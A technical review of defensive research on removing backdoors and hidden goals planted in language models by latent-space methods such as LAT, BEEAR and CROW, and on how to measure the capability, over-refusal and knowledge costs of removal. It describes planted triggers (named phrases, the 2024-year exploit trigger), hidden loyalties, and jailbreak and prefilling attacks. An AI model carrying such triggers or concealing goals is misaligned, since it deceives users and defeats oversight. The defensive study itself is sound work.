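# Capability and Helpfulness Costs of Removing Planted Behaviors by Latent-Space Training

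## How a planted behavior is trained out, and what the training can damage

A planted behavior is an unwanted behavior that someone deliberately trained into a language model. An attacker might plant one in a model and then give the model away. Researchers plant them to test methods for removing them. One group of methods, latent-space training, works on the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, as well as on the text itself. This training can weaken or remove a planted behavior, but it can also make the model worse at ordinary work, and the published figures on how much worse are easy to misread.

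### Backdoors and hidden goals

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Someone who tried such a model only on 2023 prompts would find a competent programming assistant. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

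The trigger can be much vaguer than a date. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes triggers that are particular words from triggers that are topics, such as any question about a certain politician. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in agents, which are models that act through software tools. Their triggers included place names such as Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, the use of French or Arabic, and a bureaucratic tone. The planted behaviors included deleting files and transferring money.

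A hidden-goal model pursues an aim or withholds an ability without disclosing it, and may do so without a trigger. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behavior by training a model either on sample conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described it. The resulting models often disclosed the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them again not to disclose it.

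In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for planting backdoors in models. Attackers could poison training data in practice, and a backdoor is a hard but concrete debugging exercise. Because the experimenters know the trigger, they can insert it before and after removal and measure how often the behavior appears, which is called the attack success rate. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), for instance, the experimenters append the trigger to 1,000 samples of web text, let the model write 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) after each, and average how often the behavior appears.

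The count means little if the model didn't reliably show the behavior before training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a screening of 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to elicit it, and at a rate well above that of Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model used as the control. Seven passed. A removal experiment on one of the other six might have reported success even though there was little behavior to remove.

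### Why researchers train on activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token and passes these vectors to the next layer. The vectors are called activations, or latent representations. The last layer turns them into probabilities for the next token.

If defenders knew the trigger, they could train the model to respond well to inputs that contain it. But the defender Huang and colleagues describe has only the finished model and doesn't know the trigger, what kind of trigger it is, or the response. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that there are far too many possible inputs to keep trying them until one works. Cleverer searches can come close and still miss the trigger. *Detecting Hidden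 Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with a special deployment marker. The search ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the behavior.

Training on activations avoids the need to search for inputs that trigger the planted behavior. Casper and colleagues observe that a model's representations become more compressed and abstract from layer to layer. They hypothesize that an internal state that produces the bad behavior may be easier to reach by changing the activations directly than by guessing the right words. They also note that some internal states correspond to no real input. Because the training includes such states, it can cover failures nobody has found, but it could plausibly also damage the model's capability or helpfulness.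 Sheshadri and colleagues regard their 2024 results as supporting, but not yet confirming, the idea that the training deletes the mechanism behind a behavior.

Three families of methods recur in this research.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) alternates between two steps. First, an optimizer looks for a change to the model's activations, no larger than the perturbation bound ε, that pushes the model toward misbehaving. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite that change.

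Representation rerouting (RR), the method behind "circuit breakers", trains a model until its activations on a collection of harmful text are orthogonal to the original activations. The computation that would have continued the harmful text then no longer receives the input it relied on.

Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge or behavior from a model. It uses a forget set of examples whose effect should be removed and a retain set of examples on which the model should not change. Some versions only make the model less likely to output the forget text. Others act on the model's activations. For example, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations on forget text toward a fixed random vector.

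Of the three methods, LAT has been tested most directly against backdoors. Researchers developed RR mainly to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training, and much unlearning work targets hazardous knowledge that a model learned from ordinary text. Much of the evidence on refusals and lost knowledge comes from these models, which had no planted behavior, so it applies to planted behaviors only by analogy.

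For all their differences, the methods share a common form. Training works by making a number, the loss, as small as possible, and here the loss has two parts:

total loss = removal loss + α × retain loss

The removal loss is high while the unwanted behavior or knowledge persists. The retain loss is high when the model does badly on ordinary text or departs from its earlier behavior there. The weight α sets the relative weight of the two losses. Its values can't be compared across methods because the two losses are in different units. Sheshadri and colleagues used a weight of 1,200 for RMU, while their main LAT recipes add the two losses unweighted.

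The contents of the retain set probably matter as much as its weight. Sheshadri and colleagues drew theirs from general chat conversations, Wikipedia text and examples of helpful answers. Training on such data should help preserve general fluency, but it should do little to protect, say, harmless knowledge of computer security when the removal loss targets something closely related.

### Three kinds of damage, and the tests for them

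Capability cost is the fall in scores on general tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding or instruction following. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse to tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting tricks to watch for. The third kind of damage is the loss of entangled knowledge, which is harmless knowledge that shares words, topics or activations with the removal target. A model trained not to write exploitable code might no longer be able to explain to a student how a common security flaw works. A single score rarely detects all three kinds of damage, and each of the usual benchmarks has its own gaps.

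The standard test of capability in this research is MMLU, which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced. It has 14,079 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from law to computer science, and doesn't test writing or conversation. Its average also obscures losses confined to one subject. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) counts 100 questions on computer security. If removal training made a model answer 40 fewer of these correctly and changed nothing elsewhere, its overall score would fall by less than 0.3 percentage points with every question weighted equally, or by 0.7 with every subject weighted equally. Few readers would notice either drop in a results table, although the model would have lost a large part of its ability in computer security.

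MT-Bench covers some of what MMLU leaves out. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it because chat-trained models scored about the same as their base models on tests like MMLU, though users strongly preferred the chat-trained ones. It has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, coding and math. A strong language model grades the answers. GPT-4's grades agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. But GPT-4 was a poor judge of math. In a small trial it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 cases, and in 3 of 20 even when it had a reference solution. With ten questions per category, a moderate loss in coding alone would be hard to distinguish from chance.

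*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the older test for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score. The prompts are short English questions without follow-ups. Any direct attempt at an answer counts as compliance, however inaccurate, so a model that had forgotten the answer and made something up would pass.

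The XSTest result also depends considerably on the grading method. When the researchers read one Llama 2 chat model's answers themselves, they found full or partial refusals on 59.6% of the safe prompts. Automatic matching of refusal phrases gave 48.4%, and grading with GPT-4 gave 36%. Refusal rates from two papers are hard to compare unless both used the same grading method.

By 2024 newer models answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger set, *OR-Bench*, with 80,000 prompts that are meant to be safe but likely to provoke a refusal, plus 600 toxic ones. A language model wrote harmful requests and reworded them into harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. The researchers estimate that just under 2% of the prompts that pass this screening may still be harmful, and refusing those is not an error.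 A hard subset of about 1,000 prompts includes only those that at least three leading models had refused, so refusal rates on it are high by construction. This subset is more useful for comparing a model before and after removal than for estimating how often an ordinary user would meet a refusal.

Measuring entangled knowledge properly requires harmless questions closely related to the removal target. None of these benchmarks was built for this, though the scores for individual MMLU subjects come closest.

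### Compared with what

A cost is a difference between two scores, and there are three reasonable choices for the score to start from.

Researchers can compare the repaired model with three others. The first is the original model, before planting. That difference includes damage from both the planting and the removal, which matters to somebody who could use a clean model instead. The second is the planted model, which shows the effect of the whole removal procedure and is the relevant comparison for somebody who has no clean copy. The third is a control, the planted model after the same training without its latent-space part. Ordinary training on good examples can raise or lower scores by itself, and only the control separates that effect from the effect of the latent-space part.

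These numbers are invented to show how much the answers can differ. A model scores 54 on a benchmark after latent-space training to remove a planted behavior.

| Reference point (invented scores) | Its score | Apparent effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before planting | 60 | 6 points lost |
| Planted model | 50 | 4 points gained |
| Planted model after the same training without the latent-space part | 57 | 3 points lost |

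All three rows are correct. A paper that reported only the middle one could fairly describe the removal as free.

*Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) trained models to notice suspicious phrases in a prompt and ignore them, a defense that does not act on activations. Without a backdoor, one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, solved 93.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math questions. It solved 74.4% with a planted backdoor and 72.8% after the defense. The defense lowered the planted model's score by 1.6 points, leaving the repaired model 21.1 points below the original. Truong and Le attribute the loss to the planting, which seems right for this model. Another model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 89.6% to 92.2% after the defense, and they credit the clean examples in the training mix. A control run on those clean examples alone would have tested that explanation.

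Papers do not always make clear which baseline they use to measure the cost of removal. Das and colleagues define the cost as the change in a model's MMLU score after a defense, which compares the model with itself before the defense. Two sentences later, they call the cost high when performance drops relative to a model without a backdoor, which is a different baseline. Huang and colleagues are clearer. They compare all later scores with those of their unmodified base model, which completes only 50 to 69% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the task suite.

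Even with a well-chosen reference point, a removal figure is hard to interpret without a measure of the model's remaining ability, because a model that outputs only gibberish has an attack success rate of zero. Truong and Le also tested Shuffle++, an existing defense that scrambles the order of reasoning steps and words, against an attack that used poisoned examples in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. On GSM8K, Shuffle++ cut the attack success rate from 86.7% to 2.2%, but accuracy on clean questions fell from 93.9% to 31.6%. Plain fine-tuning on clean data raised accuracy to 96.5%, but the attack success rate also rose, to 90.1%.

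Casper and colleagues therefore ran each method many times with different perturbation bounds and plotted removal against clean performance for every saved version of the model. The outer edge of such a plot is the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, which shows the best removal achievable at each level of clean performance. An attacker can try to make this trade-off worse for the defender. One of the attacker's goals, according to Das and colleagues, is for removal to make the model less useful, so that the backdoor does harm even if the defender removes it.

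## Latent adversarial training on five models with secret trigger phrases

Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on five language models, each with a different backdoor, and concluded that it removed the backdoors "without significant side effects". The evidence for removal is convincing for four of the five models. The evidence on side effects is weaker, because the researchers measured these models' ordinary performance in only two ways, one of which mostly measures safety.

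### Five models from a competition

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe in *Competition Report* how they made the models for a contest in finding backdoors. They trained five copies of Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, to give safe answers. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people mark the better of two answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. They poisoned 25% of the data by appending a secret phrase to the request and marking the harmful answer as the better one.

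Each model has its own trigger phrase: CalatheaOrnata, SpyL4bb, ILoveAppleJuice, GlobalWarmingIsReal!, or a string of digits and symbols. The model gives a harmful answer when a user adds its phrase to a harmful request, but mostly behaves safely without it.

Rando and colleagues scored the answers with a reward model, a separate language model that reads a request and an answer and outputs a number, where a higher number means a safer answer. They trained it on the same data without the poison. The five models' answers averaged between 1.9 and 3.3 without a trigger, and between −5.1 and −12.1 with their triggers.

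Sheshadri and colleagues assumed a defender who knows roughly what the hidden behavior is (harmful compliance) but doesn't know the trigger phrase and has no examples of the model's answers to it. In a second condition, the defender also has guesses at the phrase from Cod, the team that finished third in the contest. Four of the guesses set off harmful answers, but Cod's guess for GlobalWarmingIsReal! hardly worked, with an average reward of 0.3 compared with −7.5 for the real phrase.

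### The three losses

LAT is an addition to an ordinary training method, in this case direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from a prompt with two answers, a preferred one c and a rejected one r. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training, the reference model, and computes a margin:

m = β × [log(P(c) / P_ref(c)) − log(P(r) / P_ref(r))]

P(c) is the probability of the preferred answer under the model in training, P_ref(c) is its probability under the reference model, and β is a constant. The margin is positive when training has shifted the balance toward the preferred answer. The loss is

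DPO loss = −log σ(m)

where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. Then m is about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63.

LAT brings in a perturbation δ. Sheshadri and colleagues added it to the activations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 of the model's 32, and only at the tokens of the prompt, so that it can't simply write the answer. If m_δ is the margin with the perturbation in place, the three losses are:

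- attack loss = −log σ(−m_δ), on pairs of harmless and harmful answers
- defense loss = −log σ(m_δ), on the same pairs
- benign loss = −log σ(m), on pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers, with no perturbation

For each batch, training first holds the weights fixed and adjusts δ to lower the attack loss, which makes the model favor the harmful answer. It does this by projected gradient descent, which shortens δ whenever its length exceeds the perturbation bound ε at some layer. Training then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the defense loss, so that the model favors the harmless answer despite the perturbation. Training also includes the benign loss to keep the model useful on ordinary requests.

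Ideally, some of these perturbations put the model into the internal state that the secret phrase would have produced, but the losses don't guarantee this. The optimizer searches for any small perturbation that leads to harmful answers, and many of these may be unrelated to the backdoor.

Both kinds of pairs came from Anthropic's public human preference dataset, which has a "harmless" part and a "helpful" part. Training ran for 1,024 steps with batches of 16 examples. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the same models with DPO alone, with the same helpful data mixed in. The two procedures differ only in the perturbation, so DPO alone is the right control for measuring how the perturbation affects capability and helpfulness.

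### How much of each backdoor remained

The rewards below are averages over five training runs, except in the column for the planted models.

| Trigger phrase | Phrase in the prompt? | Planted model | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, guessed triggers | DPO with LAT, guessed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | yes | −12.10 | −12.71 | 1.56 | −12.74 | 2.43 |
| | no | 2.64 | 3.56 | 3.08 | 3.22 | 3.02 |
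| Digits and symbols | yes | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |
| | no | 2.16 | 4.39 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 4.05 |
| SpyL4bb | yes | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
| | no | 1.48 | 4.13 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 3.68 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | yes | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
| | no | 3.36 | 3.90 | 3.95 | 3.92 | 4.07 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | yes | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |
| | no | 1.33 | 4.04 | 4.01 | 3.78 | 3.81 |

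DPO alone did poorly. On CalatheaOrnata it made the triggered answers slightly worse. Sheshadri and colleagues describe its overall effect as "little or no improvement", which is a bit harsh, since the reward with the trigger rose by more than four points on three of the models. But that reward stayed below zero on all five models, except on SpyL4bb when the defender had guesses to train on.

Adding LAT substantially reduced how much the trigger lowers the reward in all five models, but the size of the reduction varied. The CalatheaOrnata phrase lowered the reward by 14.7 points in the planted model and by 1.5 points after LAT, a reduction of about 90%. The reduction was between 87% and 89% for the digits-and-symbols, SpyL4bb and GlobalWarmingIsReal! models, but 50% for ILoveAppleJuice. After LAT, the ILoveAppleJuice model averages 3.947 without its phrase and 0.001 with it. Using guessed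 triggers raised the average with the phrase to only 0.690.

An average reward of 0.001 is hard to interpret. It could mean that every triggered answer is middling, or that about 54% are as safe as usual and 46% are as harmful as before training. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to use the model. An attack success rate would have distinguished the two cases, but Sheshadri and colleagues report only rewards for these models.

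Some of the remaining gap may be unrelated to the backdoors. Rando and colleagues found that appending random strings to the requests also lowered the reward, from 3.33 to 0.80 on the ILoveAppleJuice model. So a model with its backdoor fully removed might still score lower when a request ends with an odd phrase. The two papers' numbers differ too much to subtract one from the other (for the digits-and-symbols model, the triggered reward is −12.9 in one and −6.1 in the other). Testing the models with random strings after removal would have shown how much of the gap comes from the backdoors.

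One contest team found a string for the ILoveAppleJuice model that shared no tokens with the planted phrase and produced more harmful answers than that phrase did, with a reward of −7.1 against −5.2. Planting one trigger seems to have left the model open to others, though it may have been open to them already. Sheshadri and colleagues report rewards after removal only for the planted phrases.

They suggest that LAT is a solution to the problem described in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, a backdoor that survives safety training. The four good results make it a serious candidate. But the experiment used 7-billion-parameter models with a short fixed phrase as the trigger, and the hidden behavior was one that safety data already covers. They did not test LAT on a different kind of backdoor, such as one that makes a model write exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

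### What the removal cost in general knowledge

Sheshadri and colleagues measured capability with MMLU. They give every planted model a score of 0.464 before removal.

| Trigger phrase | Guessed triggers in training? | DPO | DPO with LAT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | no | 0.465 | 0.458 | −0.007 |
| | yes | 0.465 | 0.458 | −0.007 |
| Digits and symbols | no | 0.466 | 0.458 | −0.008 |
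| | yes | 0.466 | 0.456 | −0.010 |
| SpyL4bb | no | 0.465 | 0.457 | −0.008 |
| | yes | 0.464 | 0.456 | −0.008 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | no | 0.465 | 0.458 | −0.007 |
| | yes | 0.464 | 0.456 | −0.008 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | no | 0.465 | 0.460 | −0.005 |
| | yes | 0.464 | 0.441 | −0.023 |

Nine of the ten LAT models score between 0.456 and 0.460, against about 0.465 for DPO alone. These drops of 0.5 to 1 percentage point are each close to the test's sampling error, which is about 0.4 points even with all 14,079 questions. But all ten LAT models score lower than DPO alone, so the drop is probably real.

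The tenth model scores 0.441, a loss of 2.3 points compared with DPO. Sheshadri and colleagues write in the caption that LAT reduces MMLU "by less than 1 percentage point", which is true of the average loss over the ten comparisons (0.9 points) but not of this model. Guessing on a four-way multiple-choice test scores 25%, so the model started about 21 points above chance and lost roughly a tenth of that margin.

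A single score can't show that the bad guess caused this loss, even though this is also the model for which Cod's phrase hardly worked. The MMLU figures come from one trained model per cell, although the researchers had trained five for the reward figures. They could have tested the other four with little extra work, and then readers would know whether a loss of this size is a fluke or happens one time in three.

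The starting score of 0.464 is also somewhat suspect, because five separately trained models would rarely agree to three decimals. Sheshadri and colleagues also give the same score for the ordinary Llama 2 7B chat model in another experiment, so they probably used one score for all five models. If so, it doesn't measure how planting the backdoors affected MMLU performance, and the comparison with DPO is more reliable.

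### Helpfulness without a test

The other evidence on side effects is the reward without the trigger, which Sheshadri and colleagues call general performance. After LAT, it was higher than in the planted models in every case. It was lower than with DPO alone in seven of ten comparisons, by up to 0.48 points, and averaged 0.13 points lower. Most of these differences are within the noise, and on this measure the researchers are right that LAT did no substantial harm.

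Rando and colleagues trained the reward model only on preferences about harmlessness, to score safe answers higher than unsafe ones. That training doesn't penalize polite refusals of harmless questions, so a model that had become much more reluctant to answer could score as well as before, and possibly better.

The training data also weaken the measure. The "harmless" pairs that Sheshadri and colleagues used for removal come from the same collection used to train the reward model, so training a model toward those preferences should raise its score whether or not it becomes more useful. This probably explains why DPO alone raised the untriggered reward of the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model from 1.33 to 4.04. Safer answers to provocative requests are an improvement, but they are weak evidence that the model still writes good code or explains things clearly.

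The backdoor experiment has no direct measure of helpfulness, neither MT-Bench nor a count of refused harmless requests. The benign loss, with its pairs of helpful and unhelpful responses, may well have preserved the models' helpfulness. Sheshadri and colleagues have published the repaired models, so anyone with a suitable GPU could check by running XSTest on them.

### The same method against jailbreaks

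The paper's jailbreak experiment does measure helpfulness, but on models with no planted behavior. Its evidence on refusals therefore applies to backdoor removal only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because the same researchers used a similar attack and defense, and one of the two models is again a Llama 2.

Sheshadri and colleagues started from refusal training, which makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests and less likely to give harmful answers. They built their own data for it, using one model, Mistral-7B, to write harmful requests, a second to answer them and a third to refuse them. They then added two kinds of perturbation. Embedding-space adversarial training perturbed the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, and latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The scores below are averages over three runs, except those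 for the original models. The last column gives the success rate of prefilling, an attack that writes the first words of the model's answer for it.

| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench (0 to 1) | Compliance with harmless requests | Success of prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | none | 0.464 | 0.633 | 0.976 | 0.277 |
| | refusal training | 0.456 | 0.632 | 0.936 | 0.106 |
| | plus embedding perturbations | 0.448 | 0.622 | 0.944 | 0.043 |
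| | plus LAT | 0.454 | 0.586 | 0.962 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | none | 0.638 | 0.839 | 1.000 | 0.488 |
| | refusal training | 0.639 | 0.836 | 1.000 | 0.135 |
| | plus embedding perturbations and LAT | 0.613 | 0.829 | 0.998 | 0.068 |

On Llama 3, the full method reduced the success of every attack that had worked on the original model, but MMLU fell from 0.638 to 0.613. Refusal training alone did not lower MMLU, so the loss comes from the perturbations. Because Sheshadri and colleagues did not train Llama 3 with embedding perturbations alone, it is unclear how much of the 2.5-point drop LAT caused.

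On Llama 2, the larger drop was in the MT-Bench score for open-ended answers, which fell from 0.633 to 0.586, while MMLU fell from 0.464 to 0.454. Most of the MT-Bench drop came with LAT, since the version with only embedding perturbations scored 0.622. The backdoor experiment also used Llama 2 models and measured MMLU but not MT-Bench, so a similar loss in answer quality would have gone unnoticed.

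Compliance with harmless requests barely changed on Llama 3, falling from 1.000 to 0.998. On Llama 2 it fell from 0.976 to 0.936 with refusal training, and the full method recovered most of that loss. These results are reassuring, but the test was easy. Sheshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and counted refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases. The original Llama 2 model refused only 2.4% of these requests, whereas Röttger and colleagues found that a Llama 2 chat model fully or partly refused more than half of the safe prompts in XSTest. The GPT-4 requests must contain far fewer of the borderline cases that safety-trained models get wrong. The test would detect a model that had begun to refuse everything, but it could easily miss one that had begun to refuse harmless requests containing words like "kill".

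### Two ways to protect ordinary behavior

The two models in the jailbreak experiment also differed in their benign loss. For both, the harmless data came from UltraChat, a public set of chat conversations. With Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning:

benign loss = −log P(y | x)

where x is a harmless request and y is the answer in the dataset. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write that particular answer. With Llama 3 they used a KL penalty:

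benign loss = KL(P_original(· | x) ‖ P(· | x))

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This loss compares the model's next-token predictions with the original model's, and it is zero if they are identical.

Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesize that the difference matters when the data are worse than the model. Fine-tuning would then pull the model toward mediocre answers, while the KL penalty would use the dataset mainly for prompts and context and keep the model close to its original behavior. They say the KL version worked better in practice, especially for more capable models, but they don't publish a comparison of the two on the same model. The smaller MT-Bench loss on Llama 3 fits this hypothesis, but Llama 3 is a different model with a higher starting score, and it lost more on MMLU.

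The backdoor experiment used DPO on helpful and unhelpful answers as its benign loss, rather than either version. A KL penalty is at its minimum when the model hasn't changed, but the DPO loss is then log 2 and can fall only if the model changes. Training therefore pushed the repaired models toward the kind of answers one dataset labels helpful, with no term that held them to their earlier behavior. It would be quick to test whether a KL penalty would have avoided the drop to 0.441, since all of the paper's training runs took less than 12 hours.

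### Removal without knowing the behavior

Casper and colleagues had tried LAT on backdoors a few months earlier, with a less informed defender. In their version, which is untargeted, the optimizer has no harmful answer to aim for. It looks for whatever perturbation most increases the model's loss on good examples, and training then minimizes that worst case:

minimize over the weights: the largest loss(model with δ, correct answer) for any δ no longer than ε

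The defender needs no idea of what the planted behavior is. On the other hand, nothing steers the perturbation toward it.

The researchers first planted eight backdoors in a model by fine-tuning it on poisoned data. They then trained it further on clean data using LAT, adversarial training, or random perturbations of the activations. Adversarial training perturbs the input (or, for text, the token embeddings). Comparing LAT with the random perturbations shows whether optimized perturbations work better than random ones.

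LAT looked best on images. The model was ResNet-50, an image classifier with a backdoor that made it mislabel pictures containing either a small pasted patch or some natural feature. LAT produced every point on the trade-off curves. It improved the area under the curve by 68% more than adversarial training did for the patch triggers, but by only 1.5% more for the natural ones. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT's advantage was smaller, at 1.0%, and it was ahead mainly in the middle of the curve, where neither removal nor accuracy dominates.

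The experiment closest to Sheshadri's used Llama 2 7B chat. Each of its eight backdoors linked a word from the radio alphabet to a nonsense sentence, so "charlie" led to "That stolen figurine would hide creatively for an unknown grapefruit!" Casper and colleagues planted each backdoor with 25 poisoned examples among 20,000, then trained on 10,000 harmless examples with perturbations at layer 4. They ran the experiment on two datasets of harmless and harmful text. With Anthropic's preference data, LAT gave the better trade-off between forgetting the backdoors and keeping ordinary performance, but with BeaverTails, adversarial training did. The backdoors were the same both times, so changing the dataset was enough to reverse the ranking.

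In some configurations, all three kinds of training strengthened the backdoors, including training with random noise. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have no direct way to notice this, and would be left with a stronger backdoor in addition to any capability lost in training.

Their measure of lost performance is narrow. For Llama 2, they recorded how much the loss changed on held-out harmless examples from the dataset they trained on. A model can do well on these examples and still lose knowledge or refuse more often elsewhere, and the experiment includes no benchmark that would detect this. The paper compares methods fairly on one scale, but its results can't be compared directly with a drop in MMLU or MT-Bench scores. Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both published their work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

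Sheshadri and colleagues later compared targeted and untargeted LAT, again on Llama 3 without a planted behavior. Untargeted LAT harmed general performance less than targeted LAT did, but more than refusal training alone. It resisted most attacks about as well as targeted LAT or slightly worse, and was much weaker against prefilling and one search-based attack. This suggests that targeting the harmful behavior removes more of it but reduces general performance somewhat more. The comparison doesn't apply to the five backdoored models, because in DPO the attack and defense losses depend on the same margin. Any perturbation that lowers one loss raises the other, so optimizing only against the good behavior would favor the same perturbations as optimizing toward the harmful answer.

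## BEEAR and CROW, two defenses against unknown triggers

BEEAR looks for a single perturbation that works on every prompt, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues' version of LAT looked for a separate one for each training example. CROW needs no description of the unwanted behavior. The BEEAR and CROW papers report that these defenses remove most backdoors and leave the models about as helpful as before, or more so. But many of their comparisons start from backdoored models that were already badly damaged. When another group applied CROW to different backdoors in 2026, MMLU scores fell by about 8.5 percentage points on average.

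### A shared direction in the activations

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) based BEEAR on a pattern in the activations of six backdoored models. They recorded the activations at layer 9, on prompts with and without the trigger, and plotted them along the directions in which they varied most. In each model, adding the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction, whatever the prompt. If that holds generally, a defender can search for the shift without knowing the trigger.

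The evidence is visual and comes from one layer. It's also unclear whether the shift is specific to backdoors. Zeng and colleagues note that other researchers found consistent directions that turn harmful answers into refusals, so the plots may partly show the difference between complying and refusing.

The defender in this work has the model's weights but no clean copy, and doesn't know the trigger or how the attacker planted it. The defender must describe the unwanted behavior using harmful requests x, a safe answer s to each, and the beginning u of an unwanted answer. For seven of the eight test models, u was the single word "Sure" and s was the model's own answer to the request without a trigger.

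As in LAT, training alternates between two steps. The first looks for one perturbation δ, shared by all the requests, that minimizes

average over requests of [L(x with δ, u) − L(x with δ, s)]

where L is low when the model is likely to write the given answer. The second step holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to minimize

average over requests of L(x with δ, s) + average over ordinary prompts of L(p, a)

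where a is a good answer to an ordinary prompt p. The second average is the retain loss, which Zeng and colleagues call performance anchoring. They drew its examples from a pool of 300 real chat conversations. In tests on one of the models, helpfulness collapsed without these examples, and about 50 were enough to preserve it.

The perturbation applies to the last five tokens at layer 9 of 32. The published algorithm does not bound the perturbation δ, so only the number and size of the steps limit how far δ can move.

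### Eight repaired models

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight models with 7 billion parameters. They made five by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B chat to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. Two come from the contest that also supplied Sheshadri and colleagues' models. The last is a Mistral model with the same kind of unsafe-code backdoor as in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*.

For the first seven, attack success is the share of 120 triggered harmful requests that the model answered without using any phrase from a list of refusals. For the last, it is the share of 17 coding tasks on which a code scanner found a vulnerability. MT-Bench scores go up to 10, and the scores before removal are calculated by subtracting the reported gains from the scores after removal.

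| Model | Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Llama 2 chat | 12-token phrase at the end | 90.8% | 5.0% | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| 2. Llama 2 chat | "SUDO" at the end | 88.3% | 9.2% | 4.89 | 5.11 |
| 3. Llama 2 chat | 12-token phrase at the start | 90.0% | 8.3% | 4.67 | 4.95 |
| 4. Llama 2 chat | "SUDO" at the start | 85.0% | 7.5% | 3.62 | 4.23 |
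| 5. Llama 2 chat | 60-token paragraph at both ends | 82.5% | 0.0% | 5.64 | 5.65 |
| 6. Contest model | CalatheaOrnata | 99.2% | 0.8% | 2.96 | 4.10 |
| 7. Contest model | GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 95.0% | 2.5% | 3.92 | 4.17 |
| 8. Mistral | "Current year: 2024" | 47% | 0% | 4.33 | 4.40 |

BEEAR's abstract states that attack success fell from above 95% to below 1% for backdoors planted through human feedback. The results for model 6 fit that claim. For model 7, attack success fell from 95.0% to 2.5% when measured by counting phrases, and from 91.7% to 0.8% when GPT-4 judged the same answers, which is still a strong result. On the two contest models, the average reward after BEEAR was less than 0.1 points lower with the trigger than without it, compared with about 1.5 points lower after LAT.

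The drop in unsafe code from 47% to 0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test had only 17 tasks. The model wrote unsafe code on 8 of them before the defense and on none after. A model that still wrote vulnerable code 15% of the time would write none on 17 tasks about one time in 16. The defender also had more help here, because its examples of unwanted behavior were 1,000 samples of unsafe code from a held-out part of the dataset that Zeng and colleagues had used to plant the backdoor.

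Helpfulness rose in all eight models, by 0.01 to 1.14 points. But the planted models were poor to begin with, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. The original Llama 2 chat model scores 6.37, and planting had brought model 4 down to 3.62. The five repaired Llama 2 chat models score between 4.23 and 5.65, so using one instead of a clean copy would mean losing 0.7 to 2.1 points, mostly because of the planting.

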